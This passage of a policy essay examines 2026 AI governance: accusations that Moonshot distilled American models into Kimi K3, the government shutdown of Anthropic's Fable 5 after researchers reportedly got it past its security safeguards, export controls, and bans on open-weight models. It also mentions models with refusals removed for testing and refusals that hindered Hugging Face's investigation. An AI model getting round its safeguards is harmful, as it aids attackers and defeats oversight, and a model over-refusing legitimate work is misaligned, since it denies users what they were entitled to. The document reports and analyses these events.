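O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, describes an April memo in which Kratsios accused mainly Chinese organisations of exploiting American models. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training on millions of exchanges with American models. Kratsios's second claim about K3, made in July, was that Moonshot had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. OpenAI's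 president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than the officials, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied from GPT.

Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusations when it released the weights. The letter's signatories defended distillation in general, though not Moonshot in particular. They described it as a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern. Critics also said Anthropic was poorly placed to make the accusations, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral standing, but it does not affect whether the accusations against Moonshot are true.

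Whether Moonshot distilled American models and how much distillation helped are separate questions. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. thezvi considers K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers, than in the much larger first stage of training.

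Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only late in K3's development, which limits how much they could have contributed to the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before K3's launch, and Fable 5 was offline for about half of that time. Moonshot could, however, have collected answers from older Claude models long before.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible, because Fable 5 hands dangerous security requests to a less capable model, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about them. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into K3's security skills.

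K3's size and design also account for some of its ability. Moonshot reports that changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Restricted chips may also have helped, so the accusations alone offer two explanations for the same results, distillation and chips. Outsiders cannot examine the best evidence, which would be the American labs' records of suspicious accounts and Moonshot's training data. Each side also benefits from its own account, because distillation makes K3 look dependent on American research and an emphasis on design makes Moonshot look like an equal.

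The effect of a crackdown depends on how much of the later training distillation supplies. If it supplies most of it, blocking distillation could set Chinese labs back by months and preserve the closed labs' lead. If it supplies only a little, the closed labs' identity checks and usage limits would inconvenience honest customers without widening the gap much.

### The facts in dispute

AISI treats the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. That may be too little time, given how slowly open-source maintainers repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Running an attack is also getting cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far.

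The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs by field. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could study a fix and exploit the flaw before users received the update. Software companies can reduce this risk by shipping updates faster.

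Astral Codex Ten argues that governments will have some warning before AI could make bioterrorism vastly more effective. Most bioterrorists have failed, and AI would probably make attacks somewhat more effective first. An early attack with few victims would then lead governments to act. The blog acknowledges, however, that because attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, models could pass through this less dangerous stage before anyone attempts one.

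Restrictions on American users would do little to reduce either danger if Amodei is right that the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Cotton's concern about backdoors is different because a backdoor could harm the companies that use the model. Keeping a compromised model out of American offices would protect those companies even if criminals elsewhere kept using it.

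Much also depends on whether any safeguard can keep working after release. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. K3's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from testing it on attacks either. Amodei mentions new training methods from Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer. Developers could test these methods the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

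## Government limits on release

Until the summer of 2026, American AI developers made the final decision about their own releases, even when they consulted officials first, as Anthropic did over Claude Mythos Preview. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a pre-release review of the most capable models. The Commerce Department then used export law against a model already in public use, and OpenAI held back a launch at officials' request. By the time Amodei called for mandatory testing in July, the US government had forced two of his company's models offline.

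### The executive order of June 2

Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could make the country less competitive in AI, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The version he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework for sharing the most capable models with the government.

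The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A classified process determines both the tests and the threshold, although officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The definition is based only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

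Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which in turn comes before any public release. If a developer gave officials a model on September 1, its partners might get it on October 1 and the public later. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last.

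Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, so the framework gives officials a say in a decision the company used to make. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it also has no public definition of a covered model, and that agencies make both decisions internally.

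Some of this secrecy is justified for the same reason as keeping a benchmark private, and published hacking tests could also reveal which attacks American officials worry about most. Hiding the threshold from the developers who have to meet it is harder to justify. METR had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which would not disclose how close gpt-oss came to its "High" category.

Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have created such a requirement without a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order cites no such statute. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced would need some other legal ground to sue.

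### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after Trump signed the order. Amazon researchers then reportedly got the model to perform security tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening.

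The bureau acted by letter. According to Harvard Law Review's blog, it used an "is informed" requirement, under which the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that might not otherwise require one. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the letter reportedly relied on rules against exports for military-intelligence use. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16.

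A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other available models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and that defenders routinely did such things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

The strength of this argument about marginal risk depends on how much the researchers unlocked. Fable 5 normally passes dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, which is much worse at carrying out attacks than Mythos 5. If the researchers got only routine help, shutting the model down prevented very little harm, but if they reached most of Mythos 5's abilities, an attacker using the same method would have gained much more. The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders have little basis for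 judging.

On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the order. On July 1, after nineteen days, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide with additional safeguards, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer has little guidance on what the department expects.

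The shutdown also raised the question of whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a prompt from abroad, which Harvard Law Review's blog describes as legally unsettled. The user receives text, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. An answer containing restricted missile designs would be much easier to classify as an export than one containing a recipe, but the order covered both. The Atlantic Council argues that export controls are suited to restricting defined uses, such as developing a weapon, and are a poor way to take an entire service offline.

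### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Commerce made its exception for Anthropic's partners, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

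Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay had lasted at least twelve days, and officials did not need an export order this time. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, since the agencies had until August 1 to finish it.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events created a licensing system. He accepts that no single step did so, but argues that together they let officials determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He considers the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already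 reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which was published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement and called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The government disclaims this in section 3(c), and there is a real legal difference. OpenAI would not have broken the order by launching GPT-5.6 as planned, whereas a person who practises medicine without a licence breaks the law. In practice, much depends on what happens to a company that refuses a request, and Anthropic's case is the only evidence. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a weakness that researchers found after release, which is different from punishing a company for skipping a review. But according to the anonymous official, Anthropic's unwillingness to cooperate was part of the reason for Commerce's action. Two weeks after Commerce acted, OpenAI did what officials asked.

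Conner's description therefore fits the events of June and July better than the word "voluntary" does. It would be less convincing if a developer had since refused a review and released a covered model without consequences. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened, because officials have not disclosed which models the framework covers.

Conner also worries about favouritism. In his hypothetical examples, the president secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. Conner concedes that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's models. His suspicion rests partly on the government's other dealings with the company. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign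 adversaries, and the company was fighting it in court. The Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release.

In mid-June, Axios described the administration's interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that affected one company at a time and had no stated rules. Conner wants Congress to replace it with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council also favours legislation, because a president can easily undo executive measures.

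### Secrecy about the framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but two days later Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

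The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government sent it 132 pages of records, which it gave to the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) stressed how little they disclosed. Protect Democracy also reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined in November to produce key documents despite that agreement.

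In *The Many Open Questions*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's testing body, AISI, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in September. The framework therefore apparently did not rule out all such sharing, though it could have required permission. Anthropic refused AISI access to Mythos 5.1 the same month, for reasons that may have been unrelated to the framework.

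An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the hacking benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Officials would have to revise the screen often, because developers keep getting more ability from the same computing power, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A fixed computing limit would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The article also describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

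### Four ways to limit open-weight models

The Commerce Department could end public use of Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic ran the only service offering the model and could switch it off. No company can switch off Kimi K3, because its weights are public. The framework also reportedly exempts open models that have already been released.

A government that wants to limit open-weight models can ban their use, control exports, require a licence to publish weights, or make developers test their models first. Some of these measures can be combined, and they reach different people at different times:

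| Measure | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | What it can do once people have copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Users and hosting companies in the country | After release | Deter businesses and large hosts, but not secret users or people abroad |
| Export controls | Domestic exporters and companies that supply a blacklisted foreign lab | Before weights or equipment leave the country | Restrict chips and services, but not the existing copies |
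| Licence to publish | Developers in the country | Before publication | Affect later versions only |
| Mandatory testing | Developers and, if the law includes them, hosting companies | Usually before release | Warn users and hosts, but not withdraw the model |

### Bans on use

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration considered several measures against Chinese open models short of a general ban. They included security warnings and an order making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A person close to the government told Axios that officials were relying on procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure, which are slower but harder to reverse. In July the White House reportedly preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds, according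 to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, but it later put off the bans it was considering.

Legal uncertainty could deter businesses from using Chinese models even without a formal ban. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make heavily regulated companies avoid these models. He warned against scaring the big cloud companies out of hosting them, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

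A formal ban would first have to define what it covers. *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives some difficult examples: a Chinese model on an American company's own servers, one that an American start-up has improved, and a modified version on a server in Europe. Such cases are common. The National Law Review reports that about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Further training changes a model's weights, so inspectors could not identify every descendant of a banned model by comparing files.

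Enforcement would also depend on the model's size. Most Americans who want to use K3 need a hosting company, and the government could monitor the limited number of these companies. It could do much less about the smaller gpt-oss and similar models, which people can run on far cheaper hardware. A ban would therefore work best for very large models, and would restrict ordinary businesses more effectively than criminals.

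Those businesses would bear much of the burden. On July 22, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against denying Americans access to open models. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Founders who depend on cheap models have an interest in the outcome, but the survey also shows that a broad ban could disrupt many products.

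### Export controls

American export rules generally do not apply to software and technical information that is already public. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it wrote a rule to control exports of the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A stricter version could forbid American developers from publishing certain weights at all, since foreigners could download them. Just Security argues that developers would then have to check who their customers were, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. It adds that export controls do little about misuse by people in the United States. They also cannot bring back weights already abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*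 that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints".

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to restrict, because labs need them to train new models and hosting companies need them to run large ones. The government could also add a lab to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations, and Lawfare reports that the administration was considering this for Moonshot. American companies need a licence to export specified goods and technology to organisations on the list. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for it to buy equipment for K3's successor. The listing would not by itself prohibit Americans from running a copy of K3, although cautious lawyers might advise against it.

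Companies that use Chinese models may already face export problems, according to the National Law Review. For example, an engineer who sends restricted technical data to a model running on servers in China could be exporting that data. Running a downloaded copy on the company's own machines avoids this risk, so the rules can make an open-weight model safer to use than the same developer's online service.

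Export controls on American models may also help foreign competitors. Lawfare criticises the assumption that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best models from rivals. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, around the time Fable 5 went offline. An American testing centre thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and foreign customers could keep using it whatever the Commerce Department decided. GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper, so the shutdown may not be why companies switched.

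### Licences to publish weights

A licence is better timed than a ban because officials decide before anyone has a copy. But the US government can only require one from developers under its jurisdiction, and Moonshot would not need its permission to publish in China. An American licensing office would also have to decide what to compare a new model against when judging how much risk it adds. With K3 already available, stopping a slightly weaker American model would do little to reduce attacks, even if both models were dangerous.

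American courts might treat a licensing requirement for model weights as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards.

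The dispute over encryption in the 1990s is the closest precedent. The government required an export licence to put encryption software online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Supporters of open weights can argue that publishing a model is like publishing a program. Their opponents can answer that weights, unlike source code, communicate almost nothing to a human reader.

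If courts did treat weights as speech, Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, would suggest some necessary protections. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court before imposing a lasting ban, and to prove that the film was unprotected. Under a similar rule, officials who wanted to stop a developer from publishing weights would have to persuade a judge within a short time, even if that meant showing the judge classified test results.

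Congress could go further and classify research on dangerous AI capabilities, as it did for nuclear weapons research in the Atomic Energy Act. That would restrict knowledge of training methods as well as the release of weights. The constitutional objection would be stronger, because research papers are clearly speech.

### Mandatory testing

An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should not be exempt from safety requirements. It says developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce significant, foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. It also argues that the companies that campaigned in July against restrictions went too far.

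Such a law would have to state what happens after a bad result. If the developer may publish anyway, the test serves as a form of disclosure, which could still give defenders time to prepare. If officials may block publication, the test is effectively a licensing requirement and raises the same constitutional questions. Amodei's proposal does not specify which rule would apply.

Testing can still be useful after people have copied the weights. A law could require American hosting companies to offer only models that have passed an evaluation, whoever developed them. This would be effective for most users of K3, which is too large for them to run themselves. CAISI and AISI tested K3 within a week of its launch. But evaluators would need a way to handle modified copies. If someone removed a model's refusals, the original test would not cover the new version unless the evaluators had also removed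 the refusals and tested the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that Congress exempt AI labs from antitrust law only if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent evaluation. The labs want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The proposal could give American developers an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, but it would bind only the labs that wanted the exemption and would not bind Chinese labs.

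The executive order assigns classified tests to a group of agencies in which the NSA has the main role. The government's civilian testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has struggled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that would pay for between 16 and 33 of the simplest audits and nothing else. The centre has had no permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months.

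The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices (América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Unless the centre publishes its results, mandatory tests would inform officials but not the hospitals and companies choosing a model.

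### The European Union's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

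The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

Kimi K3 has probably crossed the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Training is commonly estimated to take about six operations per active weight for each token of text. K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Moonshot reported for the earlier Kimi K2. K3's licence also might not qualify for the exemption, since it restricts large companies that sell access to the model.

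The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, this could end official downloads and perhaps hosted services in Europe, but private copies would keep working. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues argued that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

### China's draft export controls

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are subject to Chinese law, so Beijing can stop them from publishing a model, which Washington cannot do. In July 2026, Chinese officials led by the commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, about limits on sending model weights and training data abroad. But Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in a speech. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* explains that Beijing was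 trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security and its own ability to control them.

In October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding advanced AI to the country's list of controlled exports. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and AI agents for national defence. It also covers technology behind models that were trained on important Chinese data or that meet technical thresholds, which include 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards.

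K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a new model of the same size would meet the size threshold. By the six-operations estimate, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training to meet the computing threshold, which seems unlikely, so a limit based only on computing power would probably not have covered it. Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, would fall below the size threshold, as would most of the smaller models that people run on their own machines.

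The Chinese draft leaves foreigners free to use many of these models through apps, websites and online services. By contrast, Commerce's order against Anthropic cut off an online service whose underlying weights had never left the company. If China required permission to export the weights of the most capable models and often refused it, foreign customers would have to use those models through Chinese companies' online services. Those companies could then monitor users, raise prices or withdraw a model, as American labs already can.

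The ministries took public comments until November 15 and say most AI technologies would remain eligible for export. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. That may be enough to worry foreign companies, which have to decide years in advance which models to build on.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

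Leaders of other countries had already seen what an American restriction could do. At the G7 summit in June, where Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the same lunch, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next". He thought doing so would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that use their models.

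Countries that want to avoid this risk can use open-weight models instead. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will instead adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. It warns that if the United States restricted its own open-weight developers, these users would turn to Chinese models. Many already have. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. That figure covers only one service, and it includes people who pay a host as well as those who could run the weights themselves.

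At a July forum, APEC, an Asia-Pacific economic organisation that includes the United States and China, encouraged its members to support open-source models with strong security. The statement does not oblige either government to let its companies publish weights. A country that has downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using and modifying it even if both governments tightened their rules. Once newer models overtook it, the country would have to improve the model itself or find another supplier.

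## How far the labs resemble a profession

Governments give doctors and lawyers an exclusive right to do their work, but no government has given AI developers such a right. In the eight cases below, control came from owning a model, a test or a service, or from intervention by officials.

The earliest case is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Two recent graduates announced a replica that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

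| Case | Object of control | Stated ground | Who decided | Who could appeal | What weakened the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Weights of the largest version | Misuse | OpenAI | Nobody | Outsiders' replica |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Training methods and data | Competition and safety | OpenAI | Nobody | Rivals' comparable models |
| FrontierMath, 2024–25 | Test problems and the sponsor's name | Test validity, ownership of commissioned work | OpenAI and Epoch AI, by contract | Nobody | A forum post about the funding |
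| gpt-oss, 2025 | Versions retrained to do harm, threshold for "High" | Safety, for the retrained versions | OpenAI, after outside advice | Nobody | Public weights that others could retrain |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The whole model, details of unfixed flaws | Danger of cyberattacks | Anthropic | Nobody | Cheaper models that found some of the same flaws |
| Verified access, 2026 | Permission to use hacking skills | Danger of cyberattacks | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for its own models | Rejected applicants, but only to the same company | The open-weight GLM-5.2 |
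| Fable 5 shutdown, June 2026 | A service already open to the public | National security | Commerce Department | Anthropic, in private talks | Those talks and new safeguards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Americans' use of Chinese open models (proposed) | National security, alleged copying | White House officials | No known procedure | Public weights, opposition from businesses |

Safety or security was at least part of the stated reason in seven of the eight cases, and professions justify their licences in much the same way. But in the six cases that private organisations decided themselves, no outsider could overrule them.

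The labs' control usually weakened because someone else had a similar model. But a rival can match a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it or which questions its testers asked, so secrecy about methods and tests can outlast a lead in ability. A medical licence does not weaken when more people learn to operate, because the law bars unlicensed people even if they can do the work.

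### Five marks of a profession

AI research most resembles a profession in its knowledge. Universities teach its theory, and researchers review one another's papers. Abbott thought that abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine other people's problems as its own, and the labs have begun to do this. Biologists and security agencies used to be the main groups asking whether a novice could make a dangerous virus. OpenAI now also treats this as a question about a model's test scores, with a threshold it sets itself, although it still needs virologists to write good test questions. However, much of a lab's advantage is know-how that its staff pick up at work, including which experiments failed, and Freidson associated that kind of learning with crafts.

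An AI lab may hire anyone, and anyone with enough money may start one. Neither requires a degree, examination or licence. The money needed is a serious barrier. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined a well-funded attacker who still could not build such a model from scratch. But investors decide who gets past this barrier, and they are not responsible for protecting the public.

The labs have no legal monopoly either. Moonshot did not need the American labs' approval to compete with them. Pre-release review could favour established companies, which have staff to negotiate with officials, but it does not reserve AI development for them.

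Peer discipline is even weaker. A medical board can end a doctor's career, while no association of AI developers can stop a member from training models. Labs could expose one another's failings, but Google DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Finally, doctors owe their patients duties that are supposed to come before an employer's profits. A lab's duties to its customers come mostly from contracts it drafts, and its duties to the public come largely from its own safety policies. The European Union's AI Act adds legal duties but imposes them on the company that supplies a model, much as product law imposes duties on a manufacturer.

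### Prescription medicines and verified access

Prescription medicine is a good comparison for verified access because it is useful to many people but dangerous in the wrong hands. Anyone can read the label and the published research, but a patient needs a licensed clinician's prescription to buy the drug.

| | Prescription medicines in the United States | Verified access for security work |
|---|---|---|
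| What the public can read | Labels, trial results, textbooks | Entry requirements and some test scores, but few training methods |
| Who approves the product | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The developer, with secret government review of some models |
| Who decides which users qualify | State licensing boards | The company that sells the model |
| How users qualify | Degrees and examinations | Identity checks, a description of their work, sometimes outside credentials |
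| Where the approval counts | At any pharmacy in the state | With one company |
| What follows a refusal or withdrawal | Usually reasons, a hearing and a route to court | Sometimes another application to the same company |
| Who checks each use | The clinician and the pharmacist | Automatic filters and the model's own refusals |

The requirements for verified access are more public than the table may suggest. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant and accepts certificates and accreditations that the security industry already issues, so it relies partly on an existing occupation to identify competent people. It also limits the number of users per organisation in the higher tiers to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, whereas a medical graduate who meets every requirement for a licence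 can expect to get one.

Approval for verified access may not cover a lab's newest models. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for customers who have only Daybreak Blue, its lower tier of verified access. By contrast, a doctor can normally prescribe a new drug as soon as it reaches the market, although some drugs need a special registration.

The labs differ most from a profession in how they handle appeals. In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that verification did not support "retries or appeals". By November OpenAI sometimes allowed another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user reported passing the identity check but still being ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly.

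OpenAI also removed some people's access that August because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would get their access back, whereas a licensing board that cancelled a doctor's licence by mistake would have to restore it. One person in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported losing a working account overnight and then seeing a message that the account might be ineligible. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often OpenAI makes mistakes.

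One argument for lighter procedures is that rejection does less harm. A doctor who loses a licence loses a livelihood, while a rejected security researcher can still use the ordinary model, try another company or download GLM-5.2. Another is speed, since Anthropic aims to decide on basic applications in two days, which would be impossible with a hearing for each one. The first argument is weaker for a firm that has built its services around one company's model, and it would weaken further if open-weight models fell behind.

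The roles do not exactly match those in medicine either. When a security firm uses Claude on a client's behalf, Anthropic requires the firm's staff to review the work, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm is like the doctor, the client is like the patient, and Anthropic is like a drug manufacturer that also runs the licensing board.

Medicine offers a much closer parallel. The acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so American prescribers, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a safety programme. The manufacturers run it, but the FDA requires it and approves its rules. Even with a regulator, a company can use a safety programme to hinder competitors. Mylan, which makes generic drugs, accused Celgene of using the safety programme for thalidomide as an excuse to withhold samples that Mylan needed to develop a cheaper version. In 2019 Congress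 gave generic manufacturers a right to sue for samples. Rivals of an AI lab have no comparable right to test its restricted models.

### Publishing knowledge and restricting practice

These examples suggest that professions publish their knowledge but restrict who may practise it, while labs restrict their knowledge and sell its use to almost anyone. Anyone may read about surgery, for example, but few may perform it, whereas OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 widely without publishing how it had built the model.

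Professions do keep some knowledge private. Licensing examiners hide their questions for the same reason benchmark designers do, and accounting firms treat their audit manuals as private property. A surgery textbook also leaves out much of what a surgeon learns by operating. Posner thought professions keep some knowledge unwritten on purpose.

Some AI developers are exceptions too. IBM and the Swiss consortium both disclosed how they built their models. Verified access is a different kind of exception, because it restricts practice. Anthropic published a long account of what Claude Mythos Preview could do but let very few people use it.

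The contrast therefore works best for ordinary abilities. For the most dangerous ones, a closed lab may restrict both the training methods and the use. It can also restrict use more narrowly than a profession does. Lawyers' exclusive rights cover routine paperwork as well as murder trials, while a lab can let the public write software with a model and block only requests for help with attacks. If a restriction should match the danger, this is an advantage over many licences. But such targeting can fail with serious consequences, as it did when Hugging Face met refusals during its investigation.

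### Companies and their employees

Doctors hold medicine's privileges as individuals and keep their licences when they change jobs. A researcher who leaves an AI lab loses access to its models and records, because these belong to the company, and may also have to stay silent. In 2024, South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported current and former staff as saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies.

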